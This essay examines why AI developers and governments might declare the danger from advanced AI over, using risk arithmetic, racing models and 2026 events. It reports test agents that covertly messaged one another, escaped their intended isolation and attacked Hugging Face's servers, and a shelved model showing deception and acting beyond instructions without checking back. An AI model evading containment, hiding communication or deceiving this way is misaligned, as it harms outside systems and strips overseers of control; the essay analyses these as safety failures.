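# Commercial and political incentives to announce that AI danger has passed

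## What would it mean to announce that AI danger has passed?

Many researchers, and several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), think the technology could cause a catastrophe. They worry that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI systems will escape human control. In the worst cases, the damage would be worldwide and permanent. One of these dangers may someday end, or become small enough to justify relaxing precautions. An all-clear is a public statement that this has happened.

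The people best placed to announce that AI danger has passed usually gain from doing so. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can sell more freely once customers and regulators stop worrying. A government can take credit for keeping its citizens safe, and a researcher can take credit for solving a famous problem. They mostly gain before anyone can know whether the announcement is true. That is a reason to examine the announcement closely, but not to reject it. A drug company also profits when a trial finds its drug safe, and the drug may well be safe.

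All-clears differ greatly in scope:

- A developer states that one model is safe to release.
- A developer or a government states that one precaution can go, such as a testing requirement or a limit on what a model may connect to.
- Someone states that the whole period of danger is over, for every model and every developer, including models that nobody has built yet.

Users begin to test a claim that a single model is safe on the day of its release, and the model's more common faults are likely to come to light soon. Lifting a precaution is harder to judge, because the precaution may have guarded against something rare. Only a catastrophe could clearly refute the claim that the whole period of danger is over, and by then the refutation would be of little use. Being right about individual models or precautions doesn't establish this broader claim, because a developer could be right about each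 of its last twenty models and wrong about the next, and its record would not be evidence about a rival that tests less carefully.

### Never dangerous, under control, or over

Three different messages can sound like an all-clear: that there never was a danger, that the danger is under control, and that the danger has ended.

Outright denials are common. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball treats the idea that AI will destroy humanity as a story the AI industry has imposed on the public. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the fear of AI to a century of failed forecasts. These include the warning after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and Hans Morgenthau's judgment in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war.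 President Trump has also dismissed the risk of extinction.

Even if a denial of danger turns out to be correct, the precautions may have been reasonable. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which later proved physically impossible. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) still counts this as a real risk at the time, because people have to make decisions based on what they know then.

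Other writers deny one danger but affirm another, a difference easily lost in a headline. None of the following three pieces is a general all-clear, though a hurried reader could mistake any of them for one. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but added that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

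Anyone who says that a danger is under control concedes that it still exists. The sea behind a Dutch dyke is as dangerous as ever, and people can live below sea level because others maintain the dyke. Similarly, when a developer calls its model's risks manageable, the claim depends on continued testing, monitoring and security, so it doesn't justify ending them. Only an end to the danger itself would justify that. If the developer then relaxes any of these safeguards, its claim becomes an announcement that the danger has passed.

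### The acute risk period

Anyone who announces that AI danger has passed assumes that the danger was temporary. The idea that humanity is going through a limited period of unusual danger is older than current AI. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that humankind might be approaching "a critical phase in its career". One of his examples was nanotechnology. A destructive self-replicating machine seemed easier to build than a defence against it, so he expected "a period of vulnerability" before the defence existed.

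In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) traced the period back to nuclear weapons. He put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six for this century. He argued that humanity cannot survive many centuries at that rate, so the period must end with people either reducing the risk to a sustainable level or destroying themselves.

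The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used the phrase "acute risk period" in a fundraising appeal (MIRI 2017). MIRI argued that to reach a good long-run future, humanity would first need a long stable period to work out what it wants, which it could not have under the threat of catastrophe. MIRI thought that ending the threat would take some new technology, and expected a deliberately limited AI system to be the most likely way to develop it in time.

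LessWrong's wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term broadly, covering any means of destroying civilization, including nuclear war, and the period ends only when humanity has spread across the stars. For AI, it is more useful to define the period more narrowly, as the years when advanced AI could cause an irreversible global catastrophe because reliable protections are not yet in place.

On this definition, the period ends when enough protections are in place, not when there is a lull, and people disagree about which protections would be enough. MIRI itself changed its emphasis, and by the time of its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) it was seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity knows much more. Before anyone builds such systems, MIRI's essay *The Problem* requires at least a scientific consensus that humanity can do so without destroying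 itself. On any of these views, someone who declared the period over would have to point to something that people had built or agreed on.

The protections also have to last. Ord calls the goal "existential security", a place where risk "is low and stays low", and *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, collects his reasoning. If humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would survive another 100 centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time it has existed so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90%. The risk in the first century is the same in both cases, so an announcement that the period is over is partly a forecast about how well later institutions will behave.

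There may also be no such end. The research organisation Rethink Priorities treats the "time of perils" as a hypothesis. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will be very low afterwards if humanity gets through. If one dangerous technology keeps following another, nobody will ever be able to make the announcement truthfully.

### What five quiet years can show

Several years without an AI catastrophe would be evidence of safety, but only weak evidence. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1%, the chance of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 95%. If the annual risk is 10%, the chance is 0.90^5, or about 59%, so five years without a catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

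Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should, after those five years, put about 62% on the lower one (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.59)). That is a small shift given the stakes, since humanity's chance of escaping catastrophe over twenty years would be about 82% at the lower risk and about 12% at the higher.

Doctors have a rule for estimating the risk of an event that has not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of operations. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. If each year without an AI disaster counts as one patient, it takes about 300 such years to bring the upper limit down to 1% a year. Five years are too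 few for the 3/*n* rule, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 45% a year.

Mueller has a point that longer records count for more. No nuclear war has occurred in the 47 years since Morgenthau's forecast. At a constant annual risk of 10%, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be under 1%, so the forecast of an inevitable war looks badly wrong. At 1% a year the chance would be about 62%, so the record is still compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

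These calculations assume that the danger is the same every year, which is doubtful for AI. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with a distinction between two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk arises when they move from one condition to another, and AI is perhaps the clearest example. If the danger comes from building a system far more capable than any that exists, both optimists and pessimists would expect no catastrophe until someone builds it, so the absence of one so far is no evidence that building it will be safe.

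People disagree about how well the behaviour of weaker AI systems predicts the behaviour of stronger ones. In the comments beneath *The Problem*, one participant compares AI to a dragon raised inside a city. However long the owners spend with the harmless young dragon, their methods must work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. Another participant replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so pessimists must show why a particular change of setting matters. The same participant grants that an increase in power would matter if an AI system had behaved well only because it was too weak to gain by behaving badly. This possibility is the strongest reason not to infer safety from a clean record, since years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence.

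The record may also include close calls that were not known at the time. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended without war. According to Ord, American leaders did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons, intended for use against an invasion fleet, and they believed an attack on the island would meet only a conventional response. At sea, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Such details emerged over decades. Ord now puts the chance that the crisis would have become a nuclear war at between 10 and 50 percent, yet a simple count of years without nuclear war includes 1962.

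### The position in late 2026

AI developers had a smaller surprise of this kind in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI intended most of them to work separately and without internet access, but the agents found a way to leave one another messages, got online, and attacked outside systems in search of answers to their test questions.

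The episode resembles a failed all-clear, although OpenAI had announced nothing to the public. The company resumed a dangerous activity because a repair seemed to have worked, even though it already had evidence against that conclusion. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a service failure in early July did not grasp their significance. The security team closed a known hole and rebuilt the affected service, and OpenAI resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

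OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was still pausing some work and delaying its next model, Astra. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that experts considered the incident far from the worst they feared, partly because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the usual guardrails. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied in effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the lack of serious damage made the incident too easy to dismiss. He wrote that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The weakened guardrails limit what the incident shows about products on sale, but they do not excuse the failure of containment, which matters most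 in tests of dangerous abilities.

By September the public argument was about slowing AI development. Franzen recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the agreement between competing laboratories as rare and noted that other pressures still favored speed.

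As of early December 2026, no government, frontier developer or scientific body appears to have formally declared the acute risk period over. Most current reassurances instead deny the danger or dispute its size. Researchers therefore cannot directly study how commercial and political incentives shape such a declaration. The evidence has to come from the narrower claims that developers, officials and researchers already make about AI, and from other fields where people with a stake declared something safe and it later became clear whether they were right.

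## What do AI developers gain from an all-clear?

Developers routinely give the narrower kinds of all-clear. Whenever a frontier developer releases a model, it at least implies to customers and regulators that the remaining danger is acceptable, and it begins to benefit from that message the same day.

### What the announcement is worth

The most direct gain is an earlier release. A model in testing costs money, earns none, and loses value as rivals improve. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna a few weeks later, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On that schedule, an extra month of testing takes up most of the time a model would have as the company's best.

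An all-clear also frees the developer to train its next model. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they must do before training or releasing a model. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which requires strong safeguards even during development. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached this level. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had also paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the Hugging Face incident. A developer that judges its model to be below such a level can keep its researchers and chips working on the next one. The developer usually makes this judgment itself, because it both runs and interprets the tests.

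Developers could gain more from lighter regulation, but that gain is less certain. For example, they could avoid a law like the one Amodei (2026) recommends in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's staff, systems and records. It would also govern the pace of frontier development and limit how far AI systems may speed up the building of their successors. Such rules take time and money to follow and give outsiders some say over a release. Lawmakers who believe the danger has passed are unlikely to impose them. Amodei wants these rules for his own company, so not every developer sees them purely as a burden.

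A single developer cannot keep this gain for itself. If one company persuades Congress that the danger is over, its competitors escape the rules too, but it alone loses credibility if it was wrong. Companies have more to gain by speaking together. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord is not an all-clear, since it calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight boards, and Amodei told reporters that it was only a start.

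Investors, too, pay more for a company that can sell its best model without restriction. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reports, even as it warned of catastrophic risks. If an announcement increased investors' confidence enough to raise OpenAI's value by 1.5%, its owners would gain about $21 billion.

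Funders and staff can also make restraint difficult. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the company's largest investor, Microsoft, offered to hire him and his colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute was not only about safety, but any board that wants to stop a profitable project would face similar pressure from investors and employees.

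A business deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its email and accounts may want to hear that the danger is over, but many researchers would prefer an employer that takes the danger seriously. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This race rewards developers for taking precautions, and a developer that declared the danger over would have less reason to keep them.

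### When the gain exceeds the risk

A simple payoff model sets these gains against the possible loss. Suppose that a developer gains *B* from an all-clear, that the danger persists with probability *p*, and that the developer loses *L* if it does. On average, the developer comes out ahead if

*B* > *p* × *L*

which is the same as saying that *p* is less than *B*/*L*. The developer's loss cannot exceed what the company is worth. A bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, and the law protects its shareholders from debts beyond their investment.

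If a developer worth $1 trillion stands to gain $20 billion, the threshold is 20/1,000, so the developer profits on average whenever the chance that the danger persists is below 2%. If a mistake would do $100 trillion of harm worldwide, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and the developer had to account for all of it, the threshold would be 0.02%, a hundred times lower.

A developer that puts the chance at 1% is between the two thresholds. It gains $20 billion and expects to lose $10 billion, while the expected harm to everyone is $1 trillion. It could truthfully say that it is 99% confident, and it would probably turn out to be right, but its interests conflict with the public's over how much confidence is enough.

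The dollar figures are only illustrations, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer keeps its gain even if it is wrong. If it collected the $20 billion only when the danger really had passed, its threshold would fall slightly, to 1.96%.

- Every mistaken all-clear leads to the full loss. In practice a danger may persist for years without causing a disaster. If only one mistaken all-clear in ten ended in disaster, both thresholds would be ten times higher, at 20% and 0.2%.

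- Nobody else gains from the announcement. In fact an earlier release helps users, and Amodei says that he joined the field to speed up medical research. If users gained $480 billion on top of the developer's $20 billion, the threshold for everyone would rise to 0.5%, still only a quarter of the developer's own.

- The developer cares only about money, and it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 billion.

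- The developer knows *p*. Really it has to estimate *p*, and the prospect of $20 billion is a reason to estimate low.

The threshold also depends on the company's value. At $2 trillion, the same gain gives a threshold of 1%, so a more valuable company has more reason to be careful, unless its gain has grown in proportion. A company in trouble has less reason to be careful. If its value has fallen to $50 billion and an all-clear would bring in $20 billion, the threshold is a 40% chance of error.

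The assumption about money is most doubtful for the worst dangers. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people who run AI companies and their families, which gives them a reason for caution that the company's share price doesn't reflect. A chief executive might well refuse to accept a 2% chance of extinction for any amount of money. Yet the leaders of several developers say the risk of catastrophe is real and keep building. This is not necessarily reckless if they expect someone else to build the same systems anyway.

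### Late losses and close rivals

The payoff model so far assumes that the gain and the loss come together. For AI, the gain comes at once, but the loss may come after the people who made the decision have left or sold their shares. If a chief executive has a one-in-four chance of still owning shares when the harm appears, her expected loss falls to a quarter of what it was, and her threshold rises from 2% to 8%. If the harm is also ten years away and she discounts future money at 10% a year, the threshold rises to about 21%.

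Competition can push developers further. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. Everyone receives 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the teams mind losing to one another.

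Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. A follower that accepts defeat can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If it instead cuts its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, it wins and can expect about *s* − Δ. The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot be safer than that without losing. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. A leader ahead by at least *e* can be completely safe and still win.

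Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has more reason to take risks than one that is unsure of its position.

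Competing AI developers don't have to say anything false, but one that lowers its safety standard to stay ahead still has to tell customers, staff and the authorities that the lower standard is good enough. Competition therefore leads companies to give all-clears even when none of them set out to.

Rivalry also changes what a developer believes it would achieve by holding back. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one participant imagines a developer that gives AI an 80% chance of going well if the developer builds it quickly itself, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By stopping alone, this developer would double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. The arithmetic is correct, but every developer can make the same calculation about itself, and they cannot all be the most careful. In the payoff model, a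 company that expects a rival to cause the catastrophe anyway has little to lose by announcing that the danger has passed, because it would be ruined either way.

One remedy is to hold all competitors to the same minimum standards, so that none can gain an advantage by doing less. OpenAI proposed such standards on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each level of capability before moving to the next. The proposal does not specify the levels or what would count as passing, and these details would determine how hard it is to obtain an all-clear.

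### What it costs to hold back

On the same day, Anthropic gave an example of the time a developer can lose when it withholds an all-clear from itself. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The security was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also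 try waiting 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest competitor, or 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months. The financial cost is harder to estimate. If the delay took 1% off a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic's owners would lose $20 billion, as in the worked example.

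Several commenters on LessWrong discussed whether the sacrifice was real. One asked whether it was safety-washing (presenting products, research or practices as safer than the evidence supports), since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and could have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the delay would end around when the new Congress took office. Others answered that a false claim this public would risk exposure by an employee, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. One, in the most detailed reply, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd to do for show.

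The same reply mentions that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay set it back less than Amodei's comparison implies, because its main rival was delayed about as long. Only someone who could see Anthropic's training plans from before the decision could say how much it gave up.

OpenAI held back a model that was much closer to sale, confirming on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to what the company considered high levels of deception and to the model's willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks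 without human help.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, relays Jain's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Customers will pay for an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but sometimes the obstacle is a rule, and a persistent agent may get around that too. The model's commercial appeal and its danger therefore seem to have had the same source, and a developer in this position cannot simply remove the dangerous part and sell the rest.

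Still, OpenAI probably gave up less than a headline about a shelved model suggests. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, Beaumont calls the decision a delay, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have held it back. The timing was convenient, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and were under pressure to show they could be accountable. OpenAI may have been entirely sincere, but outsiders cannot learn from this case how much the company would sacrifice for safety when safety conflicts with good business.

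Altman has linked a much larger sum to OpenAI's confidence in its own safety. In September he ruled out a share offering in 2026, telling Fortune that, with everything happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Basu adds that Altman wanted to wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could protect OpenAI's judgment, because public shareholders might press for early releases, and Altman said the company has to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. But if the offering depends on confidence about safety, everyone who hopes to sell shares has a reason to want OpenAI to become confident soon.

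Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for waiting to list its shares. Ma recalls that the company was already leaning toward 2027 in June, before the Hugging Face incident. A top consideration then was the offering by SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September, and OpenAI could also look for private money in the meantime. Anthropic, by contrast, listed its shares in November and announced its training delay less than two weeks later, so a company with public shareholders can evidently hold back too, at least for six weeks.

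### Warnings and pledges under pressure

Other evidence from 2026 fits the payoff model better. In The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response.

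This was an unannounced all-clear within the company. The executives decided that testing could continue under the existing precautions, reportedly citing the release date. The published account does not establish whether they accepted a risk they knew to be serious or thought the employees were wrong. Either way, they would have felt pressure from a known deadline, while an accident was only a possibility.

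OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The newspaper had seen the messages, so the exchange is hard to dispute, but two warnings that came true are a selected sample. Large companies receive many warnings, and a fair test of OpenAI's judgment would include those it was right to reject.

Commercial pressure may also explain only part of the neglect. Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said that OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its infrastructure (quoted in a Chinese account of the report by 杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). But Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces such concerns back to before ChatGPT launched in late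 2022, when OpenAI had no hit product to rush and far fewer rivals. Some of the weakness was probably a habit that later deadlines made more dangerous.

Developers have also loosened the rules that would stop them from giving themselves an all-clear. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and the industry did worst on existential safety, which includes measures against losing control of AI.

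The payoff model offers an explanation for the timing. A pledge to pause improves a developer's reputation immediately, and while the threshold is years away, the developer has no product to hold back. As its models approach the threshold, keeping the pledge could mean delaying a particular release while customers are waiting and a competitor is close behind, so *B* becomes large. A company that made the pledge sincerely can therefore still have a strong incentive to rewrite it later.

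There are more charitable readings. Developers wrote their early thresholds before anyone knew much about testing these systems, and some may have been badly drawn. The Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI, and Axios notes that its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns. The seven reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. Their grades involve a good deal of judgment, but anyone can check whether a company has deleted a promise to pause by comparing the old text with the new. The comparison doesn't show whether the company deleted it for money or because it had learned something.

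### Why caution can pay

The payoff model may exaggerate the temptation, because the only loss it includes is catastrophe. Most failures are smaller accidents that happen sooner, while the same people are in charge, and that customers and regulators can see. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

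OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this. If its executives refused extra monitoring to save time, they chose badly, because within months the company had paused its frontier training and delayed a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that OpenAI itself says the pause hurt its competitive position. Altman defended the shift toward safety in partly commercial terms. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift would have a cost but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

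The payoff model can include such accidents. Let *r* be the chance that a premature all-clear leads to an ordinary accident, and let *M* be what that accident would cost the developer. The developer now gains only if

*B* > *p* × *L* + *r* × *M*

With a 20% chance of an accident that costs $60 billion, the new term is $12 billion. That leaves $8 billion of the original $20 billion to weigh against the risk of catastrophe, so the developer's threshold falls from 2% to 0.8%. If the chance of the accident were 40%, the new term would be $24 billion, and the developer would do better to wait even with no risk of catastrophe.

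This probably explains a good deal of the caution that developers show. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead at many points to stay true to its mission. He is hardly a neutral witness, and a company can also profit from warning of danger. But the six-week delay and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that developers don't always take the quickest route to market.

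The incentive works much less well for rare dangers. The developer in the example still tolerates a 0.8% risk of catastrophe, forty times the 0.02% it would tolerate if it took everyone's losses into account. It is careful because it fears accidents that would embarrass it within a year or two, so it will spend its money on preventing those. Many precautions, such as better monitoring of tests, reduce the risk of both these accidents and catastrophe. Others, such as protection against a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, might never prevent an accident that a customer would notice. A developer that dropped them would save money every year, and its sales and safety record would look the same for as long as nothing went wrong.

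## What do governments gain from an all-clear?

A developer has little financial reason to count the harm it could do to strangers, but a government is supposed to protect everyone in its territory. If officials weighed all of the public's losses, their threshold for relaxing a precaution would be about 0.02% in the earlier example, compared with the developer's 2%. But officials also have to win elections and balance budgets, and an all-clear can help with both.

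A government that declares a danger over can take credit for ending it. It also avoids the burdens of regulating, which include hiring experts who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, defending the rules in court, and taking the blame for whatever the rules delay. It can hope for faster growth. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has accelerated the American economy and lifted the stock market. The government also frees its country's developers to compete with those of rival states.

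A government gets credit only if people believe that the danger was real. It can get the other three gains just as well by denying that there ever was a danger, so a government that cares mostly about growth or rivalry may never announce that the danger has passed.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Voters rarely notice a disaster that a government has prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) tested whether Americans reward prevention anyway, using federal disaster spending and presidential election results in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness spending, which pays for things like moving houses off a flood plain. They then compared each county with itself across elections, to see whether the president's party did better when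 the government had spent more there. This removes the effect of anything that stays the same in a county, such as a long loyalty to one party.

The president's party gained votes from spending on disaster relief but, on average, none from spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 in future damage. Federal spending matched this voting pattern and may have been a response to it. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

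The study has some weaknesses as evidence of how voters think. Presidents do not hand out disaster money at random, so part of the link may reflect where they chose to send it. Relief also often reaches a household as a cheque, while preparedness money usually goes to a local authority. Voters may therefore be rewarding payments to themselves rather than help that comes after a disaster. The $15 figure is an average for floods, storms and similar disasters, and nobody has a comparable one for AI.

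Still, the finding suggests why an all-clear appeals to politicians. Officials get little thanks for quietly maintaining a precaution, but announcing that the danger is over lets them present years of unnoticed work as an achievement. If they then drop the precaution, few voters will object until something goes wrong. This is an inference, because Healy and Malhotra studied government spending, not announcements.

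Short terms of office add to the temptation. Suppose that dropping a precaution creates a 2% chance of disaster each year. For an official with two years left, the chance that disaster happens before she leaves is about 4% (1 − 0.98^2). Over twenty years, it is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). About seven-eighths of that twenty-year risk falls on her successors, while she can claim the credit and spend the savings now.

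Politicians, like company executives, have personal reasons to fear the worst dangers, but those reasons influence them only if they believe the dangers are real. A politician who doubts that extinction is possible will see mainly the drawbacks of guarding against it.

### Extinction and the race with China

On 10 September 2026, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He worried instead that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it did not "win AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He put the American lead over China at about a year. That same week, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the European Union was calling for global rules.

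Trump denied that there was a danger, so he did not claim credit for removing one. The gain he had in mind was an advantage over China. A serious argument for seeking that advantage is that if China would build the same systems with fewer safeguards, American caution could make the world less safe. But each government can make this argument about the other, just as each developer can make it about its competitors.

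A long lead is also a reason for more caution. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the further ahead a team is, the more precautions it can take without losing the race. If Trump's estimate of the lead is right, the United States could delay its frontier models by six weeks, as Anthropic did, eight times in a row and still be slightly ahead. Trump drew the opposite conclusion on 29 September, when he promised never to stifle the technology and said "we're leading by a lot." Rugaber and colleagues add that he gave the lead as his reason for not wanting to cooperate much with China, although the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

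If a country has to hurry both when it is behind and when it is ahead, no position in the race would justify slowing down. Trump could reply that a year is not long, that the lead may be smaller than it looks, and that second place would be intolerable. He did say that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". On that view, caution risks a serious loss however great the danger from AI, which gives a government a strong motive to think the danger small. This motive does not show that Trump is wrong about extinction, and he may well have held his view for other reasons.

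### The White House Accord

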